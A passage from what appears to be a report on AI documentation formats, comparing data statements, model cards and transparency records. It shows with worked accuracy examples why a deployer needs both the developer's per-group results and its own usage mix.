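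Preventing fraud is a sound reason for some secrecy, because a benefits office that published exactly what triggers a fraud check would help people avoid the check. But according to the guidance, the office could still explain what staff do after the software flags a claim. Security is a weaker reason, because if a general description is enough to make a tool vulnerable, the tool was probably vulnerable already. Commercial secrecy can justify withholding a supplier's design, but probably not the number of times officials overruled the software.

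Embarrassment may be a stronger motive than any of these. The guidance warns public bodies that a record can attract press attention, and advises them to get it approved by senior leaders and prepare their communications team. Those leaders will look for sentences that could cause trouble, which are often the most informative. If the rail company published that its recruiters trust the top-ranked candidates by default, a rejected applicant could quote this in a discrimination claim. The company might admit it in an internal brief and fix the problem, but the applicant would never see the brief. The ATRS guidance recommends a similar compromise for the rare tools that a public body can't disclose at all, which is to complete a record anyway and keep it private.

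## What the documents share, where they differ, and how origin and use can be joined

A public body that fills in a register entry knows how its own staff work but often knows little about its supplier's data, while the developer knows the data but often knows little about how those staff work. The table compares the main formats by who writes them and when, what they cover, and whether they are mandatory.

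| Document | Describes | Author | Written | On origin | On use | Revised | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data statement | Language dataset | Its creators | From planning onwards | Selection, language, speakers, annotators | Intended purpose, permitted uses | With each version of the dataset | No, but the ACL recommends it |
| Datasheet | Any dataset | Its creators | By release | Purpose, contents, collection, labelling | Past, possible and unsuitable tasks | No fixed rule | In EU files on high-risk AI, from December 2027 |
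| Nutrition label | Dataset | Label's authors, with experts | Once the data exist | Short summary | Warnings for particular uses | In later versions | No |
| Model card | Trained model | Developer | At release | Training data, where possible | Intended and excluded uses, results by group | With new versions | No |
| EU and California data summaries | General-purpose model or generative system | Developer | When it becomes available | Sources, sizes, dates | Almost nothing | After substantial changes | Yes |
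| System card | Whole system | Developer | At release | Usually little | Risks, tests, safeguards | With new versions | Mostly voluntary |
| FactSheet | AI service | Supplier | At release | Models and data behind the service | Purpose, test results | With every change to the service | No |
| Reward report | System that its owners keep retraining | Its owners | Before launch and throughout use | Goal, algorithm, data | People affected, monitoring, log of changes | At set dates and after events | No |
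| Use case card | One use of a system | Developer | During design | None | Purpose, users, other people, steps | No fixed rule | No |
| US source attributes | Predictive tool in health records | Maker of the record system | On supplying the tool | Development data | Intended and cautioned uses, local results if any | By the developer; hospitals can edit | Until 28 December 2026 |
| EU impact assessment | Use of a high-risk system | Some deployers | Before first use | Taken from the developer's instructions | Process, people, risks, oversight | When the deployer sees a change | From December 2027 |
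| UK transparency record | Public body's tool | The public body | From the pilot stage | Models and data, sometimes vaguely | Role of staff, scale, appeals | After major changes | For central government |
| Context brief | Planned use | Organisation that may adopt the system | Before it chooses tests | Existing documents, as background | People, decisions, pressures, open questions | No fixed rule | No |

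Developers know where a system came from, but they document it while its use is still only planned, so their entries on use are nearly always forecasts, however detailed the form. Deployers write later, when they know how the system is used, but they have to get the facts about its origin from a supplier.

Two formats clearly depart from this pattern. A reward report can cover both a system's origin and its use if the organisation that designs the system also runs it. The US source attributes came closest to combining two organisations' knowledge, because a hospital could add its own results to the developer's entries.

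Most legal duties in force in December 2026 also separate origin from use. The EU and Californian data summaries have no section on where a system is used, and British records can describe the training data only vaguely.

Reviews of the research literature found a similar imbalance. For *The landscape of data and AI documentation approaches* (2023), Micheli, Hupont and colleagues screened 2,237 papers and identified 36 distinct formats. Eighteen covered only data, four only models, and 14 both. AI developers were among the intended readers of 32 formats, but only six were meant for the people whose data a system uses or whom it affects. Micheli and colleagues conclude that most formats neglect the system as a whole, including human oversight, hardware and the "operational context of use". They classified the formats by reader and left the question of who should write them to later research.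 They found papers mainly through citations of six well-known formats, so they probably missed documents that governments had developed independently.

*Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues, 2024) classifies 41% of formats under data, 37% under models, 19% under systems and 4% under "usage". The only format under "usage" is a card on which writers declare how AI helped them produce a text, so the category doesn't cover application context. The percentages are best read as rough proportions, because they fit a total of 27 formats better than the 39 studies the review reports including. According to *Documenting use cases in the affective computing domain using Unified Modeling Language* (2022), model cards and FactSheets cover intended use, but only in very broad terms.

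### Pairing the elements of a data statement with the setting

Data statements leave deployers to describe their own setting. A simple form for this would pair each relevant element of the data statement with its counterpart in the setting. The pairing in the table is new to this report, and nobody has tested it.

| Element of the data statement | Counterpart in the setting | How a deployer could find out |
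|---|---|---|
| Language variety | Varieties that the users speak, write or sign | Have local people label a few hundred messages |
| Speaker demographic | People the system serves | Check records of patients, customers or applicants |
| Speech situation | Conditions of input: who talks to whom, for how long, how spontaneously | Watch an ordinary day's work |
| Annotator demographic | Whoever judges the output there | List the staff who accept, correct or overrule results |
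| Capture quality | Microphones, cameras, connection | Try the equipment on site |
| Curation rationale | How cases reach the system | Follow several cases from the first contact to the input |

The least obvious pairing is between the annotators, who decide what counts as a correct answer in the data, and the people who decide it again wherever people use the system. If the annotators were experts on feminism and the moderators of a sports forum are retired players, the two groups may disagree about which comments are sexist. A classifier could then match its annotators' labels almost perfectly and still seem wrong to the moderators. It is more dangerous if the moderators make the same mistakes as the classifier, because they won't correct them.

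The curation pairing matters because curators often collect rare cases on purpose. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 30% of the posts in a test collection are hateful, about 89% of its flags are correct. On a forum where one post in 500 is hateful, only about 3% of its flags would be correct, even with the same classifier and the same speakers. A deployer could foresee this by reading how the curators found their posts and estimating how common hateful posts are on its own forum.

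The two sides of a pair may also use different categories. McMillan-Major and Bender want writers to describe people in locally appropriate categories, because ideas about race or class differ between cultures. This is sensible for a dataset but makes comparison harder. An American dataset may list its speakers by race, while a clinic in India knows its patients' first languages and home districts. Language varieties have standard tags, but a tag for Nigerian English doesn't distinguish a newspaper editorial from a tweet. Where the categories don't match, a deployer could learn more by reading a hundred examples from the dataset next to a hundred of its own, if the dataset's creators can share theirs.

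Some properties of a setting have no counterpart in any dataset, such as the distance from a Thai clinic to the nearest eye specialist or the time a recruiter has to question a ranking. A form based only on the data statement would omit them, so a record of the application context needs its own entries for what happens after the system gives an answer.

### Why an accuracy figure needs both records

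When the groups in the test data match those in the setting, the comparison can give an expected accuracy in use. This is the average of the accuracies for each group, weighted by the group's share of the cases in use.

Suppose a speech system gets 95% of requests right for group A and 70% for group B. Its developers tested it on a set in which 90% of the requests came from group A. A clinic then installs it, and 80% of the clinic's requests come from group B.

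| | Group A | Group B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, from the model card | 95% | 70% | |
| Share of the test set, from the data statement | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5% |
| Share in use, from the record of the application context | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 70 = 75% |

The developers can truthfully advertise 92.5%, but the clinic should expect 75%. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term evaluation bias for this kind of mismatch between the test data and the people a system is meant for. It points out that the mismatch also affects development, because developers improve whatever raises the test score. Here, a gain of one percentage point for group A would raise the advertised figure nine times as much as the same gain for group B.

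The clinic needs both its own count of requests and the model card's results by group to estimate the model's accuracy on those requests. Without the count, it could tell from the model card only that the accuracy should lie between 70% and 95%. Without the results by group, it would know even less. An average of 92.5% on a test set that is 90% group A and 10% group B could mean 100% for group A and 25% for group B, which would give the clinic 40%, or about 92% for group A and 100% for group B, which would give it about 98%.

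The clinic doesn't use the test set's mix in its own calculation, but it still needs the data statement, because the mix shows how far to trust the accuracy for group B. If the test set had 1,000 independent requests, only 100 came from group B, so the 70% figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The margin is about 1.6 points for the advertised average and about seven for the clinic's 75%. The data statement also describes the people in group B, so the clinic can judge whether they resemble its own patients.

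The shares should be based on requests, not people. If a few patients make most of the requests, a list of everyone registered at the clinic will give the wrong shares. A few prolific accounts distorted the hate-speech tweet data in the same way.

The clinic should look at each group's results before combining them, because a good overall figure can hide a bad one for a single group, as with the smile detector.

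### Where the sum breaks down

The most common problem is probably that nobody tested the system on one of the groups that use it. Suppose 20% of the clinic's requests come from group A, 50% from group B and 30% from people who speak a dialect missing from the test data. Groups A and B contribute 54 percentage points to the overall accuracy, and the third group could add between 0 and 30, so the clinic can say only that the accuracy will lie between 54% and 84%. That range is still useful because it shows how much uncertainty a small local test of the third group could reduce.

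The sum is also correct only if the accuracy for each group stays the same outside the laboratory. If the noise in the waiting room lowers it to 90% for group A and 50% for group B, the clinic gets 58% instead of 75% with the same patients. The developers could report results for each group in noise and in quiet, and the clinic could include each combination in its sum. This works for conditions that somebody thought of testing, but not for a workflow that exists only at that clinic, such as a nurse repeating the patient's words into the microphone.

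Feedback causes a less obvious error. Suppose half of the requests from group B stop because people are tired of being misunderstood. Group B now accounts for two thirds of the requests, and the overall accuracy rises from 75% to about 78%. A manager who saw only that number might think the system had improved. If the developers then retrain the system on the clinic's remaining requests, it will have even fewer examples from group B to learn from, so the error can reinforce itself, as in predictive policing. The clinic could notice this by tracking the number of requests from each group as well as the accuracy.

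Finally, accuracy does not measure benefit. A wrong transcript that a nurse corrects in five seconds does less harm than one that changes a prescription, but each adds one error to the sum.

### New fields in the dataset document

The simplest way to document origin and use together would be to extend the data statement or datasheet with fields describing where the system is used. Everything would be in one place, and the dataset's creators already write the rest of the document.

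Dataset creators can't foresee how their data will be used, which seems a decisive objection to asking them to describe the settings of use. Gebru and colleagues concede this point for datasheets. McMillan-Major and colleagues call material in a data statement that goes beyond the dataset itself "overshoot", and would rather put it elsewhere. McMillan-Major and Bender also recommend keeping the summary to facts about the dataset, so that people can reuse it for 20 years or more. Few descriptions of a clinic's workflow would stay correct for that long.

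The number of combinations grows quickly too. If 50 organisations each use systems based on some of the same 20 datasets, there are up to 1,000 pairs of dataset and setting. The creators of each dataset would have to collect and update as many as 50 descriptions of settings they have never visited. They would also seem to vouch for these descriptions, so a deployer whose system failed could blame them for the description of its own setting.

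Micheli and colleagues would welcome descriptions of datasets that don't assume any particular use, because these would make it easier for people to find data and reuse them. They also criticise the neglect of operational context, but the two positions are compatible if different people describe the data and the operational context.

A few additions would still be worthwhile, as long as they concern the data. Creators could report how much each speaker contributed, which conditions they know are missing, and how many test examples come from each group. This information helps a deployer make the comparison without requiring the creators to guess who the deployer will be.

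### A linked record by the deployer

The deployer could instead write a separate record of the application context and link it to the documents on the data and the model. The record would name the exact version of the system, give the local half of each pair, and state who compared the two halves and what they concluded.

Linking documents is an established practice. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) describes a recommendation that model cards refer to the datasheets for their data. Version 3 of the data statement links to the documentation of a dataset's immediate sources. In 2018, several groups were calling for algorithmic impact statements, modelled on environmental impact reports for construction projects. These statements were meant to cover the data, but the proposals didn't specify how, and Bender and Friedman offered data statements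 that year to fill the gap. An impact statement with a data statement attached would document both the data's origin and the system's use.

The foresight objection mostly does not apply to deployers, because they describe what they can see. They still have to predict some things before the first day of use, such as how much busy staff will trust the output, but they can correct the record later.

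Linked records also keep the number of documents and comparisons manageable. Twenty datasets and 50 organisations would require 70 documents. If each organisation's system relied on three of the datasets, there would be 150 comparisons, each made by the organisation that needs the answer. A single record can still have too many combinations to check, since six pairs with only three categories each give 729. But a clinic needs to consider only those that occur often there or could do serious harm, which may be fewer than ten.

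Responsibility is clearer than in a shared document, because each organisation answers for what it wrote. But a developer can describe its data honestly, and a clinic its patients, without anyone comparing the two descriptions. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act won't solve this problem, because it covers only the setting that the developer intends. The linked record should therefore include the name of the person at the clinic who made the comparison.

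The design also has practical weaknesses. A link is useless if the linked document is empty, as many model cards are, or if the deployer isn't allowed to read it. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?* criticises the EU's code for general-purpose models for not requiring developers who sign it to publish their model documentation. A hospital that buys a finished product may therefore have nothing to link to. Links also break, and McMillan-Major and Bender advise writers to include enough detail for a data statement to make sense without them. A deployer should do the same, copying the few figures its conclusion depends on.

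Software could help with the links. Russo and Vidal (2024), in *Leveraging Ontologies to Document Bias in Data*, built a machine-readable vocabulary with 389 classes, such as datasets, tasks, harms and measures of bias, and defined the relations between them. A program could use it to find every measurement of a certain bias in the data behind a product. But "application" in this vocabulary means a type of product, such as speech recognition, and none of the core concepts represents a particular workplace. Like McMillan-Major and colleagues, Russo and Vidal warn that automation can discourage careful thought.

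### One document for the whole system

The remaining option is a single document that covers the data, the models, the product and the place of use. Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues see a shift towards such documents, which include the operational context and how a system's parts depend on each other. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) describes system cards as already covering training data, architecture and deployment context, but it proposes a separate document for evaluations, so the system card still doesn't hold everything.

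There is a good argument for describing the assembled product as a whole. The Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document* explains that models which work well separately may not work well together, and that connecting them can slow a system enough to affect its users. Someone who read only the documents for the individual components could miss both problems. But the supplier who assembled the product can describe it without covering every place where customers will use it.

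A supplier can foresee how a system will be used if it runs the system itself, as Red Hat does with the chatbot on its own website. But a supplier that sells the same product to 50 hospitals has to guess how each of them works, or ask all of them.

The single document would also duplicate information, because 50 hospitals would need 50 documents, each with its own copy of the section on training data. When the supplier retrained the model, all 50 copies would be out of date, and some hospitals would probably forget to replace theirs. With linked records, the supplier would update one document and tell the hospitals to repeat their comparisons.

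Responsibility is least clear in this design. Partnership on AI gives the example of a team that writes that a system keeps no logs, although a component from another team in the same company keeps them. It recommends an internal audit before publication, which can find such errors when both teams answer to the same management. But a hospital can't audit its supplier's other departments, nor can the supplier check what the nurses do at night.

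### Choosing between them

The linked record is the best choice where one organisation builds the system and another uses it, as is usual for hospitals, schools and councils. A single document makes more sense where the same organisation does both, but it should still separate facts about the data from facts about the setting, because they change at different times. New fields are worth adding to the dataset document only if they describe the data. These preferences come from reasoning about the objections, since nobody has published a trial comparing the three designs.

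A linked record needs a rule for when to repeat the comparison. Partnership on AI suggests that a team could re-evaluate a model once the data differ from the original by a set percentage. The clinic can use the sum of accuracies to choose that percentage. With accuracies of 95% for group A and 70% for group B, expected accuracy falls by 2.5 points for every ten percentage points of requests that shift from group A to group B. If the clinic wants at least 80% accuracy, group B can make up at most 60% of its requests, so it should look for another system or arrange human help before the share gets that high. The clinic in the example gets 80% of its requests from group B, so by this rule it should have found another system or arranged human help from the start.
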